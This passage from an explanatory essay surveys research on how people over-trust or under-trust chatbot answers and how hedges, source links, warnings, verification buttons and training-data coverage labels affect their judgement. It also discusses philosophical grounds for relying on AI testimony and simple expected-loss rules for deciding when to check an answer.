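Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI available, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 66 points. Confidence may have risen partly because fewer people declined to answer, since those who decline presumably report low confidence. But even if everyone who declined without AI had reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

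With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People without AI answered too often and lost about 1 cent per question, while those with AI lost about 6 cents. Payment did make people more careful with the AI's advice. They asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose. When participants in a later experiment were reminded of the payments before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, but those without AI said it 41% of the time.

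News reports combined results from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from the second experiment, which did not measure confidence. The accuracy figures combine the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%, perhaps because asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

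The accuracy figures also don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because almost all of the recorded answers were wrong. Of the 18 answers, one said the turtle was green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Another described the uniform as white with dark blue trim, when the accepted answers included "white". Someone who copied every answer would have got 6% or 11% right, depending on whether the uniform answer counts. The participants' 9% falls between these figures, so it largely reflects the quality of the advice. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the questions correctly, but they failed on the hardest one, about a character's car.

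Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. Participants had no way of knowing how the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone who has a 28% chance of being right alone and has found chatbots generally reliable has good reason to accept their advice. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily for advice that is usually right. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* covered it.

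The results still help show whether people think about coverage without prompting. The colour of a cartoon turtle is obvious to anyone watching the film, but few people write it down, so a model that learns from text may never have encountered it. Participants could have doubted the advice for this reason, but most apparently didn't. The effect appeared for both widely seen and obscure films.

### Judging a chatbot by a few answers

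People who use a chatbot regularly can also judge it by its past answers. This works fairly well with other people, because their knowledge tends to follow familiar patterns. Someone who can name the architect of an obscure chapel probably also knows who designed St Paul's Cathedral. Users expect similar patterns in language models, but these expectations are often wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants learned whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then judged how likely the same person or model was to answer another correctly. They generalised in consistent ways, but their predictions were less accurate for models than for people. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker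 ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a model answer one kind of question well may go on to use it for another kind where it fails.

This way of judging a model can mislead people about how well its training data covers a topic. When a person talks knowledgeably about a general's campaigns, listeners may reasonably assume that they have studied the general's life and would admit to not knowing what he paid for his second horse. Neither assumption is safe with a model. Models also often fail at the reverse of a question they can answer, whereas a person who knows that Bobby Paterson played bass in Love and Money can usually name the band when asked about Paterson.

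Users also tend to test a chatbot on things they already know, which are mostly well covered. Suppose a chatbot, like Model B in the earlier example, gets 80% of well-covered facts and 40% of long-tail facts right. A user who tests it on nine well-covered facts for every long-tail one will find that about 76% of its answers are right. If they expect the same accuracy for the choir's founding date, they will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 36 percentage points. They would have to check many obscure facts to discover the difference, and those are the hardest to check.

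A wrong answer should usually change a user's trust more than a right one. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 60% of the time, so they expect 77.5% of its answers to be right. After one right answer, they should raise that expectation to about 81%. After one wrong answer, they should lower it to about 64%, because a chatbot that is right 60% of the time is eight times as likely to make a mistake as one that is right 95% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that people do change their expectations of a model more after wrong answers than after right ones.

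How much a mistake should lower a user's trust also depends on how confident the chatbot was. A mistake in an answer given with 60% confidence is unsurprising and is little evidence that the chatbot's confidence figures are wrong. Mistakes at 99% should be rare, so even one gives the user a reason to doubt other answers given with the same confidence. But if the mistake was about a fact that rarely appears in the training data, it is only weak evidence about well-covered facts. A user who trusts the chatbot equally on every topic may stop believing it about the Berlin Wall because it was wrong about a little-known choir.

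Seeing a chatbot's mistakes doesn't necessarily stop people from following it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants received feedback after each question and earned money for right answers. Wrong advice still reduced their accuracy, although Shaw and Nave report that feedback and payment together may have made people somewhat less likely to defer to the chatbot. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's errors at random, so feedback could teach participants how often it was wrong but not which kinds of question it got wrong. A real chatbot's errors are less random, so users might learn more from them.

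### Rejecting right answers

People also reject good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when averaging the two views would be more accurate. Something similar can happen with artificial advisers. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy, confidence and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants didn't take these differences into account enough and benefited less from the advice than they could have.

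The timing of the advice may partly explain why people seem so much more willing to follow chatbots. In a typical advice experiment, participants give their own estimate before they see anyone else's, so they have an answer to defend. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants could see the advice before answering, and many probably had no answer of their own. If this is the reason, users may be too sceptical of answers on subjects they know and too trusting of answers on obscure ones, where a model's training data is also likely to be thin.

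In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected only about 7% of the right answers they saw from the chatbot. But when the chatbot had the right answer, they got only 71% of questions right, mainly because they often didn't consult it. When the chatbot is right, someone who consults it on half the questions, follows 93% of its answers and gets 46% of the remaining questions right alone would score about 70%. Participants may have skipped the chatbot as much because they were confident in their own answers as because they distrusted it.

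In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, compared with about half of all questions, so people had some sense of which answers to doubt. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done slightly better keeping the model's.

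## What helps users trust the right answers

People accept many of a chatbot's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. Designers have tried to improve users' judgement with hedges, links, warnings and buttons for checking answers. Making people trust a chatbot less is fairly easy, but making them doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones is harder.

An intervention improves users' judgement only if it widens the difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose users accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. Users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, then for every 100 answers they now reject 18 more right ones and 2 more wrong ones.

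### Hedges and marked uncertainty

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could use the web, and three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, with links to sources. The researchers adapted these answers from replies that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

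In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

In the table, an answer counts as accepted if the participant's final answer agreed with it. The figures for wrong answers are 100% minus participants' accuracy.

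| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person hedges: answers without one | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person hedges: answers with one | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal hedges: answers without one | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal hedges: answers with one | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
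| No AI (gave the same answer independently) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

Within each group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than acceptance of right ones. The improvement was only about 4 or 5 points, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. Because the hedges were random, any improvement must have come from what people did after reading them. Participants said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one.

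The group that saw first-person hedges was also less likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% for the group that never saw hedges). Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful in general. Overall, the group with first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for the group without hedges. The group with impersonal hedges got 68% right, which was not a significant improvement.

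A chatbot that hedged only its wrong answers should do better than one that hedged at random, but perhaps not by much. If people responded as they did to the first-person hedges, they would accept 92% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. People who learned that the hedges were reliable might take them more seriously.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with willingness averaging 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company might therefore hesitate to add hedges even if they help users. Microsoft gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. One risk is that a chatbot that sometimes hedges will seem more trustworthy when it doesn't. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this, since neither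 group with hedges accepted noticeably more of the unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I would answer it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". But the figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. All the figures the paper lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of this difference may be chance. Even so, a developer who wants to turn a confidence figure into words would need to test how people interpret those words.

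These hedges had a much larger effect than the ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because each hedge in that experiment came before a full reply with reasons and links. A user who reads "I'm not sure" and then several confident sentences with sources may forget the hedge.

A chatbot can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) had people use a chatbot to make product decisions. One group saw no markings, another saw high and low confidence marked, and a third saw only low confidence marked. On two routine tasks, where the chatbot's information was mostly reliable, accuracy was high in all three groups. On a harder task, chosen because the chatbot tended to make mistakes, accuracy was 26% without markings, 58% with both levels marked and 53% with only low confidence marked.

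People therefore did better where the chatbot was unreliable without doing worse where it was reliable, which is good evidence of better judgement. But the gain comes from a single difficult task and depended on the markings appearing where the information was wrong. Like the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the markings can help only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy well.

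Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared answers with no uncertainty information to answers that showed it for each token, for each relation (a stated connection between things) or for the whole output. People agreed with the model significantly more when individual tokens were marked. They were also more confident in their own answers than people who saw uncertainty for each relation. Perhaps a few marked words made the rest of the answer look safe. Confidence in the model's answers didn't differ significantly between the four groups. All four were more confident when the model was right, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent even without uncertainty information.

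### Sources and contradictions

Links let users check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI said they used their own web searches for 93% of their answers. That fell to 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers with links. Participants in the three AI groups clicked links for about a third of the questions, but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for roughly two-thirds. Some may have read only the titles. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

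People given unhedged answers also took longer than people without the AI, about 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6, and were less accurate. A right answer from the AI raised their accuracy by about 11 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 32. If those effects didn't vary with the AI's accuracy, it would help on balance only if it were right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges on half of the answers, that threshold drops to about 57%. It was only 37.5% in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, probably because their participants had to rely on their own reasoning when they didn't use the chatbot, whereas participants in this study could search the web.

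Links alone don't prevent over-reliance, since people in the experiment still accepted two-thirds of the unhedged wrong answers. All three AI groups had links, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the same answers and no links.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) asked people to judge the accuracy of a language model's text using fixed web results, a dynamic search or neither. Those with search results were more confident in their ratings of genuine text than those without, and those with dynamic search were the most confident. All three groups were more confident about genuine text than about hallucinations, and this difference was largest with fixed results. Search results therefore seem to reassure people more about true statements than about false ones. But these figures measure people's confidence in their own ratings, which can be mistaken.

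A contradiction between an answer and its sources gives users a more specific reason for doubt than a general warning does. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants rejected an answer because it seemed to contradict the pages it linked to. If a chatbot says that a choir began in 1974 but the date in the linked newsletter is 1947, at least one of them is wrong, and the user knows to check the founding date.

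The absence of a contradiction is weaker evidence. Meyer and colleagues found that models often repeat the same mistake when asked again, and a linked page may contain the same error as the answer. Users also have to look for contradictions themselves, by opening the source or asking the question more than once. A chatbot that checked for conflicts and displayed them would save users this work, but it would miss any mistake it made consistently.

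### General warnings

Many chatbots show a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Because the warning is the same for every answer, it can't show which answers to doubt. It might still make people more careful, or a more detailed warning might help them judge when to be careful.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested detailed warnings about health information with 500 Americans. One group saw only the usual one-line warning. Four other groups first went through a series of cards, each of which described a risk, gave an example and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, someone says they are planning a family with their partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

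Two of the four groups saw general risks of language models, and the other two saw risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also saw cards explaining how models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that the source of a statement can be hard to trace. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations and answered questions about their trust.

Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how models work had no clear additional effect (p = 0.07). The cards also did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot (an average of 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance).

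The warning cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to ordinary search for medical questions and help with managing a condition, but had no significant effect on preferences for companionship or lifestyle advice. The cards therefore made trust somewhat more specific in Lee and See's sense, because people distinguished between uses of the same chatbot, though this is still far from distinguishing a right medical answer from a wrong one.

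Participants' comments suggest why the cards didn't increase their confidence. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One concluded that AI can't be trusted, which would mean rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. The cards did teach some people to recognise faults. One participant had thought some of the example replies were fine until they read what was wrong with them.

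The effect also depended on what people already knew about language models. Among those who saw only the usual line, the people who knew least trusted the models most and felt most certain about when to use them. The cards brought their trust and certainty closer to those of better-informed participants. Only the better-informed participants became more certain. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers measured knowledge with two questions. After a strict correction for the ten comparisons they report, only the difference in certainty would remain significant.

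Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that people can become more suspicious of a chatbot without feeling any surer when to use it. The experiment measured people's trust and how certain they felt, but not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Every group also saw the usual line, so the experiment doesn't show what effect that line has.

### Prompts to think and buttons to check

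Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think about an answer before they accept it. For example, a chatbot might ask for the user's own answer first or delay showing its own. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which such designs reduced over-reliance, even among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking, though the effects vary with the task and the user. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment on house prices in which a chart of the system's uncertainty made people slow down and think analytically.

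People who accept fewer wrong answers from a chatbot may also reject more right ones, so less over-reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Thinking harder helps only if the user knows something relevant or can find it out. A user can't work out when a village choir was founded just by thinking, but a pause may remind them to look for the parish newsletter.

A small study shows how much people's reactions depend on what they already believe. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up security on a Windows computer with a chatbot's help but no internet search. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two. Eight people followed all the bad advice, and four followed some of it.

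Participants were most suspicious of advice to leave a work computer unencrypted or to weaken its screen lock, because it conflicted with what they knew. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which can sound like extra protection and fitted their existing beliefs. A prompt to think harder might have helped with the encryption and screen lock advice, but it could have made people more confident in the antivirus advice. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction is.

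Checking against outside evidence avoids this problem. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people would check a chatbot's claims if it gave them the option. The 477 participants in their online experiment thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set of examples, and the chatbot replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

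The researchers varied two things independently. The chatbot's style was either highly conversational or plainer, and the page had one of four verification options:

- no option to verify the information;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the reply;
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before continuing.

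In their journal abstract, Liao and Sundar explain that the conversational style raised trust by making people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks human judgement. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they emphasised the feeling of dealing with a social being. The explanations are compatible, but the change in emphasis is a reason to be less confident about why the style raised trust than about whether it did.

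The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. In Penn State's account of the study, McVerry writes that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When people were free to choose, nearly half clicked.

Part of the difference between people who clicked and people who didn't may come from self-selection, because sceptical people are probably more likely to check. Suppose half of the participants would rate a false claim 3 out of 7 for credibility and the other half would rate it 5. If only the first half click the button, their ratings will be two points lower than the others', even if clicking changes nobody's mind.

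The group that had to click helps with the problem of self-selection, because its members didn't choose to check. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the fairest test would compare everyone in that group with everyone who had no button. Liao and Sundar's abstract instead describes one effect for everyone who acted on the option. Some of those people had no choice, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it's unclear how much it explains.

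The experiment also can't show that the button helped people tell true claims from false ones, because the chatbot always gave false information. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. To rule this out, some participants would need to check true claims. If the button helps people tell the difference, their trust in those claims should stay the same or rise.

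People may also check less often in daily life than these participants, who asked only one question and had the button right in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day has less time to check each answer, which is consistent with people saying they rarely click through to sources. A required check would reach everyone, but people might learn to click it without reading the result. Requiring it only when an answer is more likely to be wrong would do less harm, but that again requires a good signal of which answers those are.

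### Telling users about the training data

Information about training data could help users judge which answers to trust, and there is some evidence that it affects trust. Lit and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Chen and Sundar showed people the training data and output of an AI system that reads emotions. People trusted the system more when they believed that its data and labelling were trustworthy, but they lost that trust when its performance was clearly biased.

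This suggests that people can use information about training data, but the information here describes the quality of a whole system's data. Someone who learns that a chatbot's training data are excellent may put more trust in its answers about both the Berlin Wall and the choir. Knowing how well the data cover each topic would give them a reason to treat the two answers differently.

Lit and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which people saw models' predictions about speed dates along with each model's stated accuracy. The stated accuracy affected their trust, but much less once they had seen how accurate the model really was. A coverage label might work similarly. Users would soon have their own experience to judge by on common subjects, but they rarely learn whether an answer on an obscure subject was right. The label would therefore continue to affect their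 trust on obscure subjects, and a misleading label could do lasting harm.

Designers have considered showing people information about the data. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes a description of the dataset among 12 forms of explanation that people can follow without technical knowledge. The researchers asked 32 people without technical training to choose and sort cards showing these forms for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. This design exercise helped them learn what people wanted from an explanation and where each form might be useful, but it doesn't show whether information about data leads people to accept the right answers.

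A newer approach connects an answer to the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that exactly match parts of an answer. If it found the parish newsletter, a user could read its account of the choir. This would be much more useful than a count of documents, but it works only where the training text is open to search.

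Even then, a match doesn't show that an answer is true. The matching passage may be a common phrase or repeat a misconception. Like Zhang and colleagues' word counts, the tool also misses passages that state the same fact in different words. So users would do better to read the passages as possible sources than to treat the number of matches as a score.

For most commercial models, outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes about its training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models. Such a summary can help a user estimate whether a model learned much from, say, Hungarian websites, but it is far too general to show whether any document connects a particular schoolteacher with a particular choir.

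None of these studies told people how well the training data cover a topic and then measured which answers they accepted. They therefore don't show whether a coverage label would improve people's judgement.

Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at how much labeling long-tail answers would help. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80% of well-covered questions and 40% of long-tail ones, and people ask equal numbers of each. If it labeled every long-tail answer and people responded to the labels as they did to hedges, the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones would be only about 3 to 6 points wider than with labels placed at random. The gain is small because people in that experiment didn't respond strongly to hedges and because coverage is an imperfect guide to accuracy. A label that gave a reason, such as "few documents mention this choir",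 might influence people more than a general hedge.

A proper trial would include both right and wrong answers and assign people at random to see accurate coverage labels, random labels or none. Comparing the accurate labels with the random ones would show whether the information helps people or whether any label just makes them more cautious. A fourth group could see the model's own confidence instead, to test whether coverage labels help more than a signal chatbots can already provide.

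## When relying on an answer is warranted

Coverage labels can help users only if coverage is at least part of a good reason to believe an answer. Counting how many correct answers people accept can't show whether it is. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that one user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because the interface encourages deference. Only the first user had adequate grounds for accepting it.

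### Taking a chatbot's word for it

No one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone relies on what other people, such as scientists and journalists, tell them, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) of Google note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Philosophers call what others tell us testimony, and they disagree about when it justifies a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of justification, so a tourist may believe a stranger's directions without knowing anything about that person, unless there is reason to doubt them.

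Even someone who accepts this view about strangers has reason to be stricter with chatbots, because a stranger who gives directions takes some responsibility for them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model learns from human testimony but lacks the standing of a person who testifies, because no speaker takes responsibility for what it writes. The training text can still lend an answer some support, but only if people's corrections of one another's claims survive training. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said something or the reasons to reject it. If this is right, many documents can shape an answer without the model retaining which of them a careful reader would have believed.

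So a user needs some positive reason to trust the answer. Reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, suggests one possible reason. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that AI systems needn't understand the truth as long as they reliably track it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that reliability alone is too low a standard, because people improve their knowledge by reflecting on the grounds for it, and someone who only outsources questions to a reliable process can't do that. The objection has some force, but a user can meet much of it without learning how a model works. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot gets nine in ten dates of this kind right has a reason to trust it that they can examine and revise.

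### Four grounds for reliance

A user could decide how much to rely on an answer based on how well the training data covers the question, how confident the chatbot sounds, how often it has been right on similar questions, or how easy the answer is to check.

One advantage of basing trust on training-data coverage is that the chatbot's reply can't affect it. A longer explanation makes people trust an answer more, but it doesn't change how many documents mention a village choir. Users can also consider coverage before they ask, and the way models learn gives them reason to expect it to matter. But coverage is the same whichever answer the chatbot gives. If it says one day that the choir was founded in 1974 and the next day that it was founded in 1947, coverage gives the user no reason to prefer either date.

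A chatbot's stated confidence applies to the particular answer, and in principle it can reflect things the user never sees, such as whether the model stored the fact and whether the question brought it out. But how well it reflects them varies greatly with the model and the kind of question, and a user can't tell from a reply of "95%" alone whether it reflects them.

A user can judge a chatbot by its measured track record without a theory of why models fail. The record includes errors whether they come from missing facts, failed recall, bad searches or repeated misconceptions. A user who finds that a chatbot gets half the dates of local events wrong can stop relying on it for those dates without knowing the cause. However, a record takes work to build, and it may no longer apply once the company replaces the model.

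If an answer is easy to check, its chance of being right matters much less. Someone who can compare the choir's date with the parish newsletter in ten seconds hardly needs to estimate that chance. Karnatak and colleagues draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea of a good informant, who must be competent and also show some detectable sign by which others can judge whether to rely on them. A link straight to the relevant sentence in the newsletter is a good sign of this kind. But being checkable doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and the obscure facts that users most need to check are often the hardest to look up.

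Karnatak and colleagues require a system to be accurate, signal the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its answers, and respect users' own knowledge and experience before trust in it is warranted. In their view, more of one can't make up for a lack of another. These requirements seem too strict for everyday questions. A user who knows that a chatbot nearly always gets the dates of major events right seems to have good grounds for believing it when it gives 1989 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, even without a source to inspect. The requirements make more sense in the high-stakes professional work Karnatak and colleagues had in mind, such as law and medicine, where someone may have to defend a decision later.

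### When there is no right answer to look up

Some questions have no answer that a user could check. If the choir's treasurer asks whether to buy a piano or rent one, no newsletter will settle it. For such cases, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose to test how far a recommendation survives changes to the question. Applied to the piano, their four tests would work roughly like this:

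1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two options.
3. Add a plausible detail, for example that the choir rehearses in a small room.
4. Move to a broader or related case, such as a school that needs a piano.

A recommendation has no warrant if it changes in either of the first two tests. If it first changes in the third test, it has conditional warrant, because the detail matters and the user should supply it. If it changes only in the fourth, it has basic warrant, and if it never changes, it has strong warrant.

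Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 choices between two options. For all seven models, people agreed more with one another about recommendations that stayed the same through more changes, and the relation was statistically significant for six. The tests also captured information that the models' stated confidence did not. Experts sorted a separate set of 40 questions in advance by how broadly the recommendation should hold. In all six models tested on these questions, the average result rose or stayed level from each group to the next.

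Agreement among people isn't the same as truth, and the method deliberately leaves open which changes count as reasonable. The method is weaker still for factual questions, because models often repeat the same mistake when asked again. A wrong date for the choir could survive every rewording. There is good reason to reject an answer that changes when the question is reworded, but only modest reason to accept one because it stays the same.

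### Which questions make up the track record

A chatbot's track record depends on which questions are counted. An answer about when a village choir began can be grouped with all the chatbot's answers, with its answers about local history, or only with its answers about when village choirs began. The chatbot may be right at a different rate in each group.

Reliabilists have the same difficulty, known as the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be described as vision, as vision in good conditions, or as vision in good conditions at that exact time and place. According to PhilArchive, the belief is moderately justified on the broadest description and impeccably justified on the narrowest. Conee and Feldman insist that any solution must be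 principled, because choosing a description case by case to match one's intuitions isn't a theory. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

In practice, a user needs to predict whether the next answer will be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. A benchmark score mostly measures global reliability. The user wants to know local reliability, but the more closely cases must match the user's situation, the fewer there are to estimate it from.

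Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has checked 200 answers and found 152 right, or 76%. Only 10 of them concerned local history, and 4 of those were right. The figure of 76% is precise but mostly reflects other subjects, while 40% concerns the right subject but could easily be 15 points off. One compromise is to treat the broad record as if it were *m* additional answers on local history:

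estimate = (right answers + *m* × broad rate) / (answers checked + *m*)

With *m* = 10, the estimate is (4 + 7.6)/20, or 58%. If the user later has 50 local-history answers, 20 of them right, the estimate falls to (20 + 7.6)/60, or 46%. A user should choose a small *m* if accuracy differs greatly between subjects, because the broad record then poorly predicts accuracy in any one subject.

Coverage offers a fairly principled way to group a chatbot's past answers. A user could keep one record for facts that many people have written about and another for facts that few have. They would sort each question before learning whether the answer was right, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results. Used this way, coverage complements the track record by helping to decide which past answers belong in it.

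### Combining coverage with confidence

A user can also consider coverage and the chatbot's confidence together. In another invented example, a user expects 90% of a chatbot's answers to be right on a well-covered topic and 40% on an obscure one. If the chatbot then sounds certain about an answer, how much the user should revise the estimate for that answer depends on how often the chatbot sounds certain when it is wrong.

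The calculation is easiest in odds. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. The user multiplies these odds by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers that sound certain / share of wrong answers that sound certain)

Suppose Model E sounds certain on 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. When it sounds certain, the odds that its answer is right rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Model F also sounds certain on 95% of its right answers, but on only 20% of its wrong ones, so the odds rise by a factor of 4.75.

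| Chance that the answer is right | Well-covered topic | Obscure topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Model E sounds certain | 91% | 44% | 47 points |
| Model F sounds certain | 98% | 76% | 22 points |
| Model E sounds unsure | 69% | 14% | 55 points |
| Model F sounds unsure | 36% | 4% | 32 points |

Training data coverage matters most when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Model E sounding certain tells the user almost nothing, so the user still has to go by coverage. Model F's certainty is much more informative, and coverage makes less than half as much difference when it sounds certain. If a model never sounded certain when wrong, coverage would be irrelevant whenever it sounded certain.

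Real models have resembled both Model E and Model F. How certain an answer sounds would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.58 for Model E and about 0.88 for Model F. For stated confidence, researchers have found values near 0.58 on hard questions and above 0.88 on easy trivia. When GPT-3.5 named celebrities' parents, a claim to be certain raised the chance of a right answer only from 58% to about 62%, much as with Model E. On the rarer reverse questions, it raised the chance from 13% to about 30%, so most of the certain answers were still wrong.

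The example assumes that a model sounds certain about wrong answers equally often on both topics. If Model F sounded certain about 60% of its wrong answers on obscure subjects, a confident answer there would have only a 51% chance of being right, rather than 76%. Users would then have a second reason to consider coverage, because it would affect how reliable the model's confidence is. This could happen if familiar names make a model sound certain even when it lacks the fact. A careful evaluator would therefore measure how often the model sounds certain when it is right and when it is wrong, separately for common and rare facts.

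### When a check is worth the trouble

Whether a user should rely on an answer depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the answer's estimated accuracy. Those consequences have no bearing on whether the choir began in 1974, so they should affect reliance rather than trust. Everett and colleagues likewise note that risk influences whether people act on their trust.

Suppose that checking costs *c* and reveals any error, and that acting on a wrong answer causes a loss *L*. If the chance of error is *e*, using the answer unchecked costs *e* × *L* on average. The user should skip the check only when

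*e* × *L* < *c*

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and checking it takes two minutes. If a mistake would waste 10 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute and checking isn't worth it. If a mistake would waste 100 minutes, the expected loss is five minutes, so the user should check. With these figures, checking is worthwhile once a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes. The same answer, with the same coverage and confidence, can therefore be good enough for a pub quiz but need checking before it goes on a plaque.

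The rule also shows when coverage changes the decision. If a wrong answer causes a loss of 10 and a check costs 2, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%. In that case, when either Model E or Model F sounds certain, the user should accept its answer on the well-covered topic and check its answer on the obscure one. If the loss is 100, the threshold falls to 2%, and the user should check all of these answers, since even Model F's 98% accuracy leaves an expected loss of about 2.3, more than the check costs.

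If Model E sounds certain, whether to rely on its answer depends on coverage when the loss from an error is between roughly 4 and 23. For Model F, the range is roughly 8 to 88. Coverage therefore still matters when the signal is more informative, but at higher losses.

Checks rarely catch every error, since a linked page may repeat the mistake. If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, it is worth doing when *d* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. With a 5% chance of error, a loss of 100 and a *c* of 2, a check that finds 30% of errors isn't worth doing, because it saves only 1.5 on average.

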